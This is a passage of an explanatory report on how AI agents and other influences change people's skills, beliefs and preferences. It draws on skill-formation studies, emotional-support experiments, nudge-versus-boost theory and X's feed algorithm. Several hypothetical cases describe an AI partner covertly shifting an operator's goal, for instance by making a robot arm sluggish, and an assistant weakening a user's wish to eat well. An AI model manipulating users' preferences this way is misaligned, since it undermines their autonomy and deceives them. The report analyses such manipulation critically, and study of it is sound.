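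Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with 52 programmers, none of whom had used a particular Python library before. All of them had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The difference was statistically significant (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010), and it was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either. (The gap here is 17 percentage points, so it isn't the same quantity as Bastani and colleagues' 17%.)

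How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups. Three groups had the assistant write the code or repeatedly fix it, and averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. The other three asked for explanations or only about concepts, and averaged between 65% and 86%. One of these three groups had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood what it had written.

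Differences in goals could account for some of the differences in skill between people who asked the assistant for explanations and people who delegated to it. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and they were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible. Those who stopped to ask why the code worked may have wanted to learn the library, while the rest may have wanted to be done. Because of this, and because the groups had only two to seven members, the comparison is weak evidence that asking for explanations teaches people and delegating doesn't. The comparison between people with and without the assistant avoids the problem of differing goals because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to those groups at random.

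Access to AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates read up on an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. On later tests of facts and concepts, taken without AI, those who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the advantage remained a week later. Essay quality, which the researchers used to measure higher-order skills, changed little. By this report's definitions, the AI seems to have improved the students' beliefs more than their skill.

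### Evidence about preference

Changes in preference are harder to identify, and a recent set of experiments on emotional support shows why. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled a significant emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them an AI or human partner for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

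It would be natural to read this as five minutes with an AI making people want more AI. The counts that Shi and colleagues give for people's initial choices suggest something else. About 68% of those who went on to talk to an AI had picked the AI beforehand, and so had about 62% of those who went on to talk to a human. The final gap of 24.6 percentage points therefore has three parts:

| Part of the gap | Percentage points |
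|---|---|
| Difference before anyone talked | 5.5 |
| Rise among people who talked to an AI | 2.4 |
| Fall among people who talked to a human | 16.7 |

Most of the change was towards choosing a human, among people who had just talked to one. The before-and-after figures need some caution because the two questions described the human option differently: "another participant" in the first and "a human stranger" in the second. There was also no group that talked to nobody, so we don't know how the answers would have changed without a conversation. Because partners were assigned at random, we can still tell that the kind of partner affected the choice, both for people who had first wanted an AI and for those who had first wanted a human.

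Some of this change may have been learning. Before the conversation, people's choices depended most on how much emotional support and judgment they expected from each partner. Those who picked the AI rated humans as more judgmental by 1.93 points on a seven-point scale. After talking to a human, participants rated their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected. For someone who wants to talk without being judged and has avoided people because they expected judgment, this change looks like a corrected belief and a new instrumental goal.

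The people who talked to an AI fit this account less well. They rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. Those who had wanted a human ended up rating the AI about as highly as those who had wanted an AI had rated it beforehand. Yet their choices hardly changed overall. They rated only the partner they had talked to, so their opinion of humans may have changed as well.

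Even where beliefs explain the choice, the change counts as teaching only if the new beliefs are accurate. People who had wanted a human and got one rated the emotional support they received 0.69 points lower than they had expected. They may be right to conclude that survey participants typing about 15 words a turn offer less support than expected, but it would be badly wrong to conclude the same about friends. The ratings also depended on what people had wanted. Those who had picked an AI felt more empathy from its messages than those who hadn't, although an automated check found the messages equally empathetic in both cases.

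Another group could show more directly how much of the shift was learning. Its members would read a sample of these conversations and other people's ratings of them, then choose a partner without having talked to either kind. If their choices shifted as much as everyone else's, information alone could explain the result.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) What they talked about made a large difference:

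| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The trial had no group without AI, but the non-personal group is a useful comparison because its members had the same daily contact with the chatbot and hardly changed. Getting used to ChatGPT was evidently not enough to cause the change in the personal group. That group may have learned that ChatGPT was a better listener than they had thought, which the others had little chance to discover. The personal group may also have come to like confiding in it. Either change would produce the numbers in the table.

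People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose an AI at the end, even after the researchers allowed for their initial choice. This doesn't show that validation changed their choice, since people who are warming to an AI probably tell it more about their feelings, and so give it more to validate. The choices were also survey answers, and nobody recorded whom the participants actually turned to when they were upset.

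For someone who just wants to feel better, an AI and a friend are both means to that end, and they can switch simply because they believe one works better. Someone else may want to be close to other people for its own sake. If that person stops wanting to confide in friends, a final goal may have changed, even if everything they believe about the chatbot is true. The survey question can't distinguish these two people, but asking them on the first day why they wanted a human might have.

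### When learning changes what a person wants

Sometimes the tests give mixed results because the person has changed in more than one way. The listener who comes to love opera is a good example. Two well-known accounts describe this change quite differently.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed explaining behavior as if tastes were stable over time and similar between people. They attributed a growing liking for music to skill: a listener wants musical enjoyment and produces it from listening time and accumulated musical knowledge. Suppose an hour of opera gives a newcomer 1 unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener 3, while an hour of anything else gives either of them 2. The newcomer will avoid opera and the experienced listener will seek it out, even though their tastes are the same.

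Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some description of this kind is always available, so finding one does not show that it is correct. The description has content only if there is evidence of the skill apart from the choices. An experienced listener can follow a theme through an act or tell two singers apart, and could do so for pay on a recording they dislike. On the same account, the robot operator has a growing ability to enjoy the near tray. If the only evidence of that ability is that they choose the near tray, calling it a skill adds nothing, and would let the designers of any agent describe whatever the agent did to people as teaching.

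In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that aspirants, people trying to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp, really change what they value, and that this change can be a form of learning. A student might take a music appreciation class knowing that they can't yet hear what is good about a symphony. They may need the prospect of a good grade to keep going for now, but they want to learn to value the music for itself.

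We might tell these two listeners apart by asking whether something else that gave the same enjoyment would do just as well. It would for Stigler and Becker's listener, but Callard's student would feel that they had missed what they came for. There can also be evidence of aspiration before the change, because the student can say at the start that they hope to come to care about this music. Few people say they hope to come to care about a nearer tray. When an agent's designers suggest only afterwards that a user was aspiring all along, there is much less reason to believe them.

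People who work with AI systems often start with a goal too vague to keep or abandon. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, distinguish three things that can happen to it. The interaction may reveal a goal the person already had but couldn't put into words, refine a loose goal by adding detail, or constitute a new one, changing what the person counts as success. In their example, a user asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop and, after seeing several, realizes that they want a warm, quiet neighborhood café. The pictures may have revealed a taste the user already had or created a new one.

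Fourati and colleagues suggest showing different sequences of pictures to people who start with the same request, to see whether the sequence affects where they end up. If the pictures only reveal what people already want, the sequence should make little difference. But the researchers warn that unstable preferences, learning and ordinary changes of mind can produce similar patterns.

Comparing groups that saw different sequences of pictures can deal with some of that. People who saw the same sequence will also want somewhat different things, so the difference between groups has to exceed the variation within them. The groups may also differ because they saw different options. Researchers can check this by showing everyone the complete set of pictures at the end and letting them choose again. If those who began with dim, cozy rooms still want a café and those who began with glass and steel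 still want the modern shop, unequal information no longer explains the difference, and the order of the pictures has probably helped shape what they want.

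## What reversibility shows

If the order of the pictures did help shape what people want, it matters whether the change lasts and whether they can undo it. Someone who has come to want a dim café might return to their old taste within a week. They might keep the new taste but be able to change it by looking at other pictures. Or they might be able to change it easily but see no reason to.

People use the word "reversible" to describe whether an effect fades when the influence stops, whether the person can undo it if they choose, and whether they would still want to. These questions are worth separating because their answers often differ. For example, a robot-arm operator may keep favoring the near tray for months after the influence stops, even though they are able to aim for the far one, because they have no wish to.

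### What boosts and nudges leave behind

Some researchers in public policy distinguish two kinds of influence by whether their effects fade. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) separate nudges, which steer behavior without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives much, from boosts, which build people's competence to make their own choices. An employer that enrolls workers in a pension plan unless they opt out is nudging them, because many will do nothing and stay enrolled. A course that teaches people to turn probabilities into counts ("10 in every 1,000 women" instead of "1%") is a boost, because they can later use the method on any medical statistic. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite a computer tutorial of this kind whose students showed no drop in performance after 15 weeks.

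"Nudging and Boosting: Steering or Empowering Good Decisions" proposes distinguishing nudges from boosts by removing the intervention, keeping everything else the same, and watching what people do. If their behavior goes back to what it was, the intervention was probably a nudge, since nudges change people's surroundings but not their competence. If the new behavior persists, the intervention was more likely a boost.

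Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also require nudges to be "easily reversible", but there they mean that the person can choose differently at any time. This is separate from whether a nudge's effect fades once the nudge is removed. A worker can leave the pension plan by filling in a form, whether or not the effect would fade if the employer dropped automatic enrollment.

A boost should outlast the intervention, so persistence alone doesn't show that influence was wrongful. Influence that fades isn't necessarily harmless, either. Hertwig (2017), in *When to consider boosting*, mentions a game-theoretic analysis in which policymakers choose not to cure people of a bias, even when a cure would be best for everyone at the moment, because they may want to exploit the bias later. He adds that real policymakers may not reason this way. Similarly, if a robot partner's help wears off overnight, it could be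 useful every day and still leave the operator permanently dependent on the robot.

The rule can also misclassify interventions. Save More Tomorrow is a savings scheme in which workers agree in advance to put more into their pensions each time their pay rises. If such a scheme left people with saving routines that continued after it was removed, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff would say that the nudge had turned into a boost. But people may keep doing something because they have learned how to do it well or because they have stopped thinking about it. By the same rule, an app's notifications would look like a boost if people still opened the app out of habit on waking after the notifications stopped. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, however, treat persistence as evidence of competence and don't define a boost by it, and they also require that a boost's aim be transparent to the person.

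A skill can also last while behavior reverts, so a return to old behavior doesn't show that the person learned no skill. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff expect the new behavior to persist only if it fits the person's values. Someone who learns to judge portion sizes in a course, but decides they would rather have the large dessert, will eat just as they did before. Asking them to estimate a portion would show that they still have the skill.

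### Why a changed desire is different

A person can have a skill without using it, as the dessert eater does. This distinguishes skills from desires better than how long each lasts.

Imagine a button that would put the robot arm's operator back exactly as they were before they met the partner, at a cost of $c$. The operator will press it if

$$R_{\text{now}}(\text{undone}) - R_{\text{now}}(\text{left alone}) > c$$

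where $R_{\text{now}}$ is the standard they judge by today. Take the numbers from the first section of this report. The operator who learned to handle the lag hits the far tray eight times out of ten, up from four. Pressing the button would lose four hits, so they leave it alone. The operator whose goal shifted hits the near tray nine times. Pressing the button would send them back to aiming at the far tray, which by today's standard is a loss of nine, so they leave it alone as well. By the standard they started with, pressing it would have been a gain of four.

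Both operators leave the button alone, even if it is free, so counting button presses can't distinguish teaching from a preference shift. The skilled operator doesn't need the button, because they can steer the old way whenever they like. Their skill doesn't prevent them from giving up on the far tray if they decide it isn't worth the trouble. The other operator can still aim for the far tray but no longer has a reason to. A person's existing desires still determine whether they use a new skill, but a preference shift changes some of those desires.

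The argument is strongest for final goals. If the operator switched trays as a means to some other goal, they can still judge the switch by that goal. People also want many things at once, so losing one desire rarely leaves them with no standard by which to object. An operator who no longer cares about the far tray may still care a great deal about not having been tugged around.

### Knowledge, lost skills and habits

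Knowledge seems to be an awkward case, because people can't choose to unlearn something. *The ethics of boost* (Bovens, 2025) discusses an infographic about breast cancer screening. Out of 200 women, four die of the disease without screening and three die with it, but screening also leads three women to get treatment for a cancer that would never have caused them problems. Bovens worries that women who understand these figures will skip screening and that some will die as a result. He suggests that health officials might sometimes choose to boost a little less.

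A woman who has read the figures can't unlearn them, but she can still use her own values to decide whether to go to the screening. She can weigh a small chance of being saved against a larger chance of needless treatment. *A reply to Luc Bovens* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) objects that the graphic is incomplete because it omits false alarms. It also argues that people's preferences differ too much for anyone else to make the trade-off for them.

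Beliefs should be reversible by evidence, but not at will. If someone learns figures that turn out to be wrong, the correct ones should change their mind. A false belief that persists despite good evidence is much more worrying than an accurate one that never fades. Some people would still rather not have known certain facts, such as a genetic risk. Telling them counts as teaching, but it would have been better to ask first.

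Unlike gaining knowledge, losing a skill is a change people usually want to undo. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse than their classmates once the researchers took it away. Presumably they could catch up by practicing, and most would want to once they noticed. So an effect can persist, harm the person and be unwelcome without any change in preferences. But a lost skill may later look like a lost preference. An operator who has let the partner steer for a year may still want the far tray, find that they can't hit it, and settle for the near one.

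Habits are a harder case because some people, such as smokers who wish they could quit, want to drop them and can't. The argument about changed desires doesn't cover these people, because the habit has changed what they are drawn to but not their meta-preference. For them, how hard the change is to undo matters most. Bovens notes that advocates of boosting recommend One Sec, an app that interrupts mindless scrolling, and count such tools as boosts because people use them to correct themselves. If the scrolling came back after someone deleted the app, the app would count as a nudge under the rule about fading.

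| What the influence left | Does it fade? | Can the person undo it? | Would they want to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at handling lag | Perhaps, without practice | They can simply not use it | Rarely |
| Knowledge of screening risks | Partly, as they forget | Not by choosing to | Usually not |
| Weaker mathematics after relying on a chatbot | Not without practice | Yes, by practicing | Usually, once they notice |
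| A habit of opening an app | Sometimes | Often only with effort | Often |
| Loss of interest in the far tray | Sometimes | Perhaps, by giving it another try | Often not, because that wish is what changed |

### Whether boosts are morally better than nudges

Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge versus Boost*, deny that an intervention is acceptable just because it is a boost rather than a nudge. If they are right, agent designers can't justify an intervention only by showing that it built someone's competence. They consider distinguishing the two by typical examples and by causal mechanisms, and conclude that neither way gives a moral difference without circularity. If "boost" means influence that respects a person's agency, then every boost respects agency, but we have to judge whether an intervention does so before we can call it a boost. Sims and Müller would judge interventions case by case.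 According to Mapping Ignorance's *Is boost the new nudge?*, a summary of their article, they think that the social context may matter more than the type of intervention.

Grüne-Yanoff (2018) argues in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective* that boosts and nudges differ morally. A boost works only if the person understands it, approves of it and takes part, so whoever offers it, unlike a nudger, doesn't have to prove that the person was making a mistake or would be better off behaving differently.

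This is a good defense of teaching people who have agreed to learn. But an agent can also build people's competence without their agreement. Tian and colleagues' partner could teach an operator who had no idea that it was exaggerating the arm's lag. The operator would gain the skill that a boost should produce, but through the kind of hidden influence that opponents of nudges object to. Grüne-Yanoff's argument therefore supports asking for consent, but it doesn't make an influence more acceptable merely because the result is a lasting skill.

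Bovens makes a related point with the example of a parent who learns that children eat more fruit and vegetables at longer meals, and so makes dinner 50% longer. The parent has gained a competence, while the children have been nudged. Likewise, a company that learns to use a robot partner on its staff could gain a competence while its staff are nudged. Bovens concludes that such labels help little with moral analysis, which depends on the details of each policy. Hertwig and colleagues accept that labels can oversimplify, but reply that they help policymakers see the assumptions about people behind an approach. Both can be right, because knowing that an intervention targets competence helps predict what will remain afterwards but doesn't settle whether anyone had the right to intervene.

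### An algorithm switched on and off

A large experiment on the social network X shows how hard it is to establish even whether an effect fades, the simplest fact about reversibility. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why earlier researchers had switched off the feed algorithms on Facebook and Instagram and found no change in political attitudes. The algorithms might have no political effect, or they might have one that remains after they are switched off.

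In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active users in the United States, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they mostly or always did. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

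Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off moved the index 0.017 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction, but this change was not statistically significant (P = 0.453). Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

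The raw averages for some of the questions show the pattern in more detail:

| Feed before → feed during the experiment | Republican issues among policy priorities | Investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
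| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers much like those of people who had used it all along, and the people who had switched it off still gave similar answers. We would expect this if the algorithm changes opinions fairly quickly and the change then lasts.

Gauthier and colleagues also found a way it might last. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never left it. But switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

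The experiment gives strong evidence that switching the algorithm on changed opinions, because participants were randomly assigned to switch. It also shows that switching it off for seven weeks had little effect on people already using it. The P value implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.04 around that result, so a reversal of 0.12 is very unlikely.

The experiment does not show that the shifted opinions would have lasted after the algorithm was switched off, because no participant switched it on and then off again. Those who switched it off were a different group, who had already used it for an unknown time and whose earlier opinions nobody had measured. Press coverage often left this unclear. Dolan (2026) wrote in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that turning the algorithm off "did not reverse this effect", and Nature Asia described the effects as persisting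 after users return to a chronological feed.

Perhaps the two groups respond differently. The algorithmic feed is the default, and the users who had chosen the chronological one were older and more educated on average. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on traits like these and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that the groups may still differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Seven weeks may also be too short for an old effect to wear off. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the researcher Celia Díaz Catalán says nobody knows whether the effect grows or weakens in the long run.

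Even if the effect lasts, the influence may not have stopped. Someone who turns off the algorithm but still follows the activists it recommended still reads their posts, so part of the change is in the follow list rather than in the person. They could undo that part with a few clicks per account, if they knew which accounts to unfollow and wanted to. Gauthier and colleagues did not ask whether users wanted to unfollow these accounts.

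A better test of fading would start with people on the chronological feed, switch the algorithm on for some of them, and then switch it off again for a random half of that group. Half of the people switched back would also get their old follow lists back. Comparing all of these groups with people who never switched would show how much of the change remained, and how much of that depended on the accounts they had added.

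### Measuring what is left

The same design works for any agent, and it yields two numbers that evaluators can report. One is the share of the effect left after withdrawal:

$$\text{share left} = \frac{\text{difference from the comparison group some time after withdrawal}}{\text{difference from the comparison group at the end of the influence}}$$

Suppose that after a month with a robot partner, 70% of operators aim for the near tray, compared with 30% of operators who worked alone. Six weeks after the partner has gone, the figures are 50% and 40%. The difference has shrunk from 40 points to 10, so a quarter of the effect is left. Someone who retested only the first group would compare its 50% with the original 30% and conclude that half the effect was left, because they would miss the comparison group's rise to 40%.

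The share can be zero or negative. Among Bastani and colleagues' students, the gain from the AI tutor almost disappeared, and the gain from the ordinary chatbot became a loss. The share is also unreliable when the original effect is small. If 0.06 of the 0.12 shift on X remained, half would be left. But the original effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21, so the share could be from 29% to 150% even if the researchers had measured the remainder perfectly. It is safer to report both differences along with the ratio, and to measure more than once after withdrawal.

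The other number measures how hard it is for the person to undo the effect. Evaluators could ask a random group of volunteers to try, pay them a flat fee, and record how long it takes, how much money they spend, how unpleasant they find it and how many succeed. Asking people how much money they would want to go back is less useful. An operator who asks for $50 to return to the far tray might want $10 for the effort and $40 for giving up something they now enjoy, and only the $10 reflects how hard the effect is to undo.

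How to read the two numbers depends on what changed:

| What changed | Large share left | Small share left | High cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The person learned, or lost, something lasting | The agent was mostly doing the work, or the person forgot | Harmless for a skill they can leave unused; serious for a lost skill they want back |
| Belief | Good if the belief is accurate; a concern if it is false | The person forgot, corrected it or never quite believed it | A concern if good evidence doesn't correct a false belief |
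| Preference | The shift lasted, or something the agent set up is sustaining it | It was a passing state, or the person was going along with the agent | A serious problem if they want to be rid of it, as with many habits |

A preference that lasts even though it would be easy to undo is the hardest result to interpret. The person may be glad to have the new preference, or they may have lost the desire that would have made them go back. The record of what they wanted beforehand helps, but evaluators also have to ask what the person thinks of the change now.

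## What later endorsement shows

The robot arm's operator may be glad that they now prefer the near tray, but a person's later approval may not be enough to make an influence acceptable, because they give it after the influence has changed them.

### Why approval can reasonably come late

There is good reason to trust the later verdict, because an operator who has worked with both trays knows more about them than one who hasn't. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought others should nearly always let adults judge their own interests, made an exception for cases like this. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) quotes Mill's remark that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". Mill also put less trust in people who bind themselves irrevocably before they have experienced what they are choosing.

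Teaching needs this leeway. An evening spent on chess endings with only kings and pawns will probably bore a beginner, who may not see the point until such an ending wins them a game weeks later. Few lessons would take place if pupils had to appreciate each one in advance. The beginner's later approval is also fairly trustworthy, because they wanted to win before the lesson and still do.

Dworkin uses a similar idea to defend some paternalism, by which he means interfering with someone's liberty for their own good. He describes parental restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see the sense in them, and calls the basis of the wager "future-oriented consent". But he introduces this consent as a limit on parents' power, so it doesn't follow that a child's later gratitude justifies any restriction. For adults, he asks what fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a sort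 of insurance against their own weaknesses. Even then, the authorities must prove that there is a harm to prevent and choose the least restrictive way to prevent it. *The Duty Against Paternalism* puts more weight on late approval. It argues that only consent can justify intervening in someone's life, and that the consent may come afterward.

The parent or the coach has to act before this consent exists, so they are guessing that it will come. A coach who guesses wrong has wasted someone's evening. An agent that shifts preferences can help make its own guess come true, because the person may later judge the shift by the preferences the agent gave them.

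### How an influence can produce its own approval

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made nudges famous, proposed judging a nudge by whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". In 2019, Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul raised a problem with this test. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) illustrates the problem with a person deciding whether to adopt a child. They value their friendships, volunteering and free time, and would rather stay childless. But they have talked to enough parents to know that if they adopted, they would love the child and prefer their new life. If the government nudged them into adopting, they would be glad afterwards, so the nudge would pass the test. Pettigrew thinks this result is wrong, because the government has steered someone towards an end they did not have, knowing that the steering would give them that end.

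Parenthood is what Paul calls a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two effects of such an experience. People learn what something is like, which they could not have known otherwise, and their core preferences and goals change. A new parent's approval probably reflects both knowledge that the childless person lacked and an attachment that the childless person had no reason to want. The parent's answer to "are you glad?" does not separate the two. An operator whom a partner has tugged towards the near tray may have learned almost nothing, in which case their approval rests almost entirely on the new preference.

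Often the person would have been glad either way. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test may give no unique answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy with either option. They suggest we may then have to compare how well people's lives would go, which is hard when the goods have no common measure. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, had already distinguished cases where people have clear preferences before the nudge from cases where the nudge produces their preferences.

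An experiment could randomly assign operators to one of two partners, one that shifts their preference towards the left tray and one that shifts it towards the right. If both groups end up equally pleased with their new favorite tray, their approval can't support either partner over the other. Approval can help distinguish correct teaching from incorrect teaching, because an operator who is taught that the arm lags to the left when it lags to the right will miss the tray and complain.

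An agent can win a person's later endorsement without arguing for anything. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour to explain adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get without the person deciding to adjust them. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want something else. An agent could produce the fox's reaction in an operator by making the arm sluggish when it moves toward the far tray. The operator would lose interest in reaching that far and would honestly say they never liked doing it anyway. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should decide whether an arrangement is just if the arrangement itself produced those wants. Adapting is often sensible, and someone who can no longer run may be lucky to discover rowing. But adaptation is much harder to accept when whoever imposed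 the limit uses the person's contentment to justify it.

A person's later approval may be only weak evidence that an agent taught them something useful rather than changed their preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people approve when an agent has taught them something useful, and 85% approve when it has given them a preference they would once have hated. If both were equally likely beforehand, learning that the person approves raises the probability that the agent taught them from 50% to about 51%. A complaint lowers it to 40%, which makes it stronger evidence than approval, but still fairly weak.

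### Why the earlier self is not a safe judge either

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a reason to hesitate before letting the person's earlier self decide instead. He imagines that as a young man he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this whether or not the desire lasted. Now he is older and has no desire to write poetry. If his earlier wishes had authority, he would still have a reason to write poems he doesn't care about, which most of us would find hard to believe.

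Still, the earlier self is sometimes plainly right. Pettigrew adapts an example from Elizabeth Harman about a woman, Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Deborah knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and would not swap them for any other. She will be glad she didn't wait, but that is a bad reason for conceiving now.

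Dworkin discusses another such case, Odysseus's order that his men tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. The crew may disregard his change of mind, Dworkin says, because it is the change he wanted to guard against. Alice did the same thing when she told her AI assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Parfit's young poet gave no such instruction, and nothing about how his ambition faded suggests that anyone interfered. So a verdict doesn't have authority just because it came earlier or later. What the earlier wish was meant to rule out and what caused the later one matter more.

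Pettigrew's own approach is to give every self some say. It builds on his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which combines the values a person has held in the past, holds now and will hold later, each with a weight. With just two selves, an outcome $o$ gets the score

$$V(o) = (1-w)\,R_{\text{earlier}}(o) + w\,R_{\text{later}}(o)$$

where $w$ is the weight on the later self. Applied to the operator who started out hitting the far tray four times in ten, it gives these results:

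| Option | Score by the earlier standard | Score by the standard they end up with | Combined, with $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A partner that teaches | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A partner that shifts the goal | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

This seems about right for teaching, which beats the shift unless the later self gets almost 90% of the weight. But the shift also narrowly beats leaving the operator alone, even though the original aim is completely gone. The agent can also still inflate the combined score. If it made the operator so fond of the near tray that each hit there felt twice as good, the later self's score would be 18 and the combined score 9, which is better than teaching. Preventing this would require a way to compare how much things matter to the same person at different times, and a fair way to choose $w$. An agent's designers are poorly placed to choose it, since they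 could justify almost anything they did by setting it high enough.

### Approval both before and after

A simpler repair is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew considers this a natural adjustment to Thaler and Sunstein's test, and it deals with the adoption case because the childless person would have refused. It need not spoil nudges that only work unnoticed, since Pettigrew points out that the test is hypothetical. The nudger only has to work out what the person would say if they could think it over with all the evidence and without irrational habits of thought.

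For an AI agent this is a weakness, because it lets the designers answer on the user's behalf and requires them to decide what counts as irrational. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a worker could raise their monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200 but cares much less about their retired self than about their present one. Whether they "would" approve of a nudge depends on whether we treat that attitude as a mistake to remove or as part of what they want. It is better to ask the user, and a general question such as "May this partner change which tray you like best?" doesn't reveal when or how the partner might try.

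Approving a change both before and after it happens can still fail to protect someone if the change comes in small steps. A partner might shift the operator's favorite spot a centimeter nearer in each session. The operator agrees to each shift in advance, because a centimeter hardly matters, and is content with it afterwards. After a hundred sessions the spot is a meter nearer, which the operator would have rejected on the first day. Evaluators can catch this by comparing the final result with what the operator said at the start, not only with what they said recently.

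The requirement is also too strict for some good changes. A person whose friend gets them interested in birds may never have thought about birds, and would have shrugged if asked for permission. It would be odd to hold that against the friend. An objection in advance should count for a great deal, much more than a mere lack of approval.

### Approval with full knowledge of the cause

In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), the philosopher John Christman argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how it formed. Roughly, the desire is their own if they did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted if they had been paying attention. They must also be able to reflect on themselves reasonably clearly and without interference.

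We can turn this into a test by telling people what the agent did. An operator who learns that the partner exaggerated the arm's lag for the first minute, to help them notice it sooner, will most likely shrug or be impressed. An operator who learns that the partner made the arm heavy whenever they steered for the far tray, until they stopped trying, has reason to be angry. Pettigrew notes that people can be glad of a choice and still mind that someone nudged them into it, because they wanted to make their own decisions, including the bad ones. We should therefore ask operators whether they are glad that the partner changed their mind in this way, and not just whether they like the near tray.

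Disclosure could make approval much more informative. Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, disclosure cut approval from 85% to 45% among people with an unwelcome new preference but left it at 90% among people who had learned something. Approval would then raise the chance that the person had been taught from 50% to 67%, and an objection would lower it to 15%.

Some influences teach people to welcome being influenced. A member of a strict sect may know exactly how the elders broke down their resistance, and thank them for it. Christman can reply that the sect has damaged the member's ability to reflect, but the member and an outsider would disagree about whether it has. The condition also works poorly for ordinary lessons that people resist at the time, such as when a child is made to practice scales. In practice, it may also be hard to find out what happened. The designers of a partner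 that learned its behavior by trial and error may not know why it worked, and they have an interest in describing it favorably, so someone else should write the explanation.

### Preferences about being changed

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think we need to know how people want their preferences to change. A person may want a preference that they lack. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms and feels that he is missing out. A recommender that got him to like mushrooms would help him, while one that kept him away from them because of his past choices would get in his way.

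Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender which could predict how an item would change a user should ask before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, because the item has not yet had a chance to influence the answer. They also argue that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. For example, walking past a burger restaurant changes what someone feels like eating, but not their wish to be healthy.

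Ashton and Franklin admit that meta-preferences can change, even if they are more stable than preferences. A recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their full permission. Alice's assistant did something close to this when it weakened her wish to eat well, which was a meta-preference. Appealing to what Alice wants to want to want doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant could change that too.

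Using the meta-preferences that people recorded before they met the agent would keep the agent from influencing them, but it would also hold people to old opinions about who they should become. One compromise is to let people revise the record only after some time away from the agent. A new meta-preference that appears during a month's break is at least not the immediate result of a conversation with the agent.

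### Who directed the change

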